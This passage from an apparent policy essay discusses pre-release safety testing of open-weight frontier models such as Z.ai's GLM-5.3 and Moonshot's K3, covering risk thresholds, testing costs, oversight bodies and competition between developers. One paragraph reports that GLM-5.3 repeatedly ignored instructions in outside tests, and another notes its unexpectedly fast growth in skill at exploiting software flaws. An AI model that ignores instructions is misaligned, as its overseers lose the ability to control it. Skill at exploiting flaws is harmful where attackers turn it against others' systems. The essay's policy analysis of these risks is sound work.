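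Reactions were divided. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. He gave feedback on the framework, so he is hardly neutral. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned three days after the announcement that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". DeepLearning.AI suggested in its article that the alarm might be out of proportion to the threat, but its evidence came from tests of K3, which is weaker at hacking.

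The most important decision came before any of this, when Z.ai chose how to train GLM-5.3. Axios reported that the company deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise hacking tasks. Z.ai did not expect the model's skill at exploiting flaws to grow so fast, but reviewers could have considered the consequences of such growth before training began. Tse and colleagues recommend such reviews because, they argue, a developer can't revise these choices after release.

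Tse and colleagues also leave loss of human control out of their list of added risks, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. GLM-5.3 exposed this gap when it repeatedly ignored instructions in Irregular's tests, according to AsiaOne. A developer can withdraw a hosted model that misbehaves but can't recall published weights, which is reason enough to test for such behavior before publication.

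### Vague thresholds

Neither the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework nor the Centre for Future Generations gives a score at which a model becomes too dangerous. A developer under pressure can therefore convince itself that its model belongs in a lower zone.

The best remedy is to write down the attacker, the test and the pass mark before anyone sees the results, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For the coding model, the attacker might be a gang of five who have $50,000, rented servers and six months, but can't write an exploit. The assessors could still disagree about whether this is the right attacker to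 consider, but they would have to do so before knowing which answer favoured release.

Developers have tried part of this. Many have policies that tie specific safeguards to specific abilities, and OpenAI tested gpt-oss against a threshold it had already set. Zhang's full scheme dates only from June 2026.

Clearer thresholds won't remove the uncertainty about whether a model is safe. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. Requiring proof of safety might therefore block almost every frontier model, while blocking only models proven dangerous would allow the release of some that should be held back.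 A usable rule has to specify how much testing is enough if no danger is found, such as four weeks' work by a named team with a fixed budget.

### Costs that favour large companies

A fixed testing cost is a much heavier burden for a small developer. If the tests cost $2 million, they would add 20% to the cost of a $10 million model like IBM's and 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion model. Critics of Anthropic's proposal therefore suspect that safety rules would drive Anthropic's open competitors out of the market.

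Anthropic proposes exempting smaller developers. Exempting weaker models would be safer, because a small company can build a dangerous model by training somebody else's weights further. The screening test would identify weaker models at little cost, and public testers could pay to examine the few models that score above its threshold. Governments have already paid for tests of K3, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, though the published results cover hacking in far more detail than biology. None of these tests was a condition of release, so nobody knows how long the queue would be if testing were mandatory.

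### Who judges?

Z.ai decided for itself when GLM-5.3 was ready. If Anthropic helped to set the thresholds, it would have an obvious interest in the result, and Mishcon de Reya argues that AI companies shouldn't set them alone. Governments have interests too, and an American agency might be harder on a Chinese model.

Özcan and colleagues suggest following the example of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific advisers regularly review new chemistry that could affect the Chemical Weapons Convention. A similar body could set the thresholds while separate laboratories ran the tests. Whoever decides should also give reasons. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers record the options they considered and the reasons for their choice, leaving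 out details that would help an attacker.

Repeated testing by rivals and outsiders is the part that has worked best so far. Four outside testers, one of them a competitor, agreed that GLM-5.3 was unusually capable for an open model. Published weights make it easy to repeat tests in this way. The closest equivalent before release has been the joint test of K3 by Britain and the United States, but they are allies. A joint test by American and Chinese agencies would be more convincing to both sides, though much harder to arrange.

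### Developers abroad

An American testing law can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model, though Just Security's plan to admit only tested models to the American market would give the company a reason to comply. Websites that distribute weights could add pressure by asking for a test report before they host a frontier model. Tse and colleagues consider these sites one of the main remaining places for checks, though they note that the original restrictions often disappear when someone uploads an altered copy. A developer could also move to a less demanding site.

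Hedlin favors persuasion backed by money. The United States would share methods for making open models safer with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. It would also promise to pay American developers, on delivery, for open models that meet set performance and safety standards. He thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. If both countries had frontier open models, they could accept the same limits, but if the United States had none, any limits it proposed would look like an attempt to hold China back.

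The payments would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai, but they could give customers a safer alternative. The US Energy Department already has a programme to promote open models, but not on the scale Hedlin wants. Z.ai's delay, though flawed, is some evidence that a Chinese developer will adopt part of a safety procedure without an American law requiring it.

### When a rival publishes first

Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on a general index of ability. The index didn't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous. Still, a developer that holds back its weights can lose users to a competitor.

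Judging each model by its marginal risk worsens this problem, because each release makes the next easier to justify. Tse and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the danger that has built up across releases. Such a review might justify stricter rules for the next level of ability, but withholding a copycat model would still not be useful.

The first open model to reach a new level of capability should therefore get the most scrutiny. Moonshot already uses a version of this test, since it tried to keep K3.1 Pro from extending the frontier of hacking ability. But the scrutiny would delay the first developer's release, and a competitor a few weeks behind would catch up in the meantime.

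If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all agreed to host each new frontier model for 60 days before publishing its weights, none would fall behind the others by waiting. They would probably need a government's approval, because competition authorities dislike agreements between rivals about when to launch products. Companies jointly promised to publish safety policies at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, but Zhang notes that it is unclear whether such commitments would hold under pressure. So far, Moonshot and Z.ai have each set their own waiting periods.
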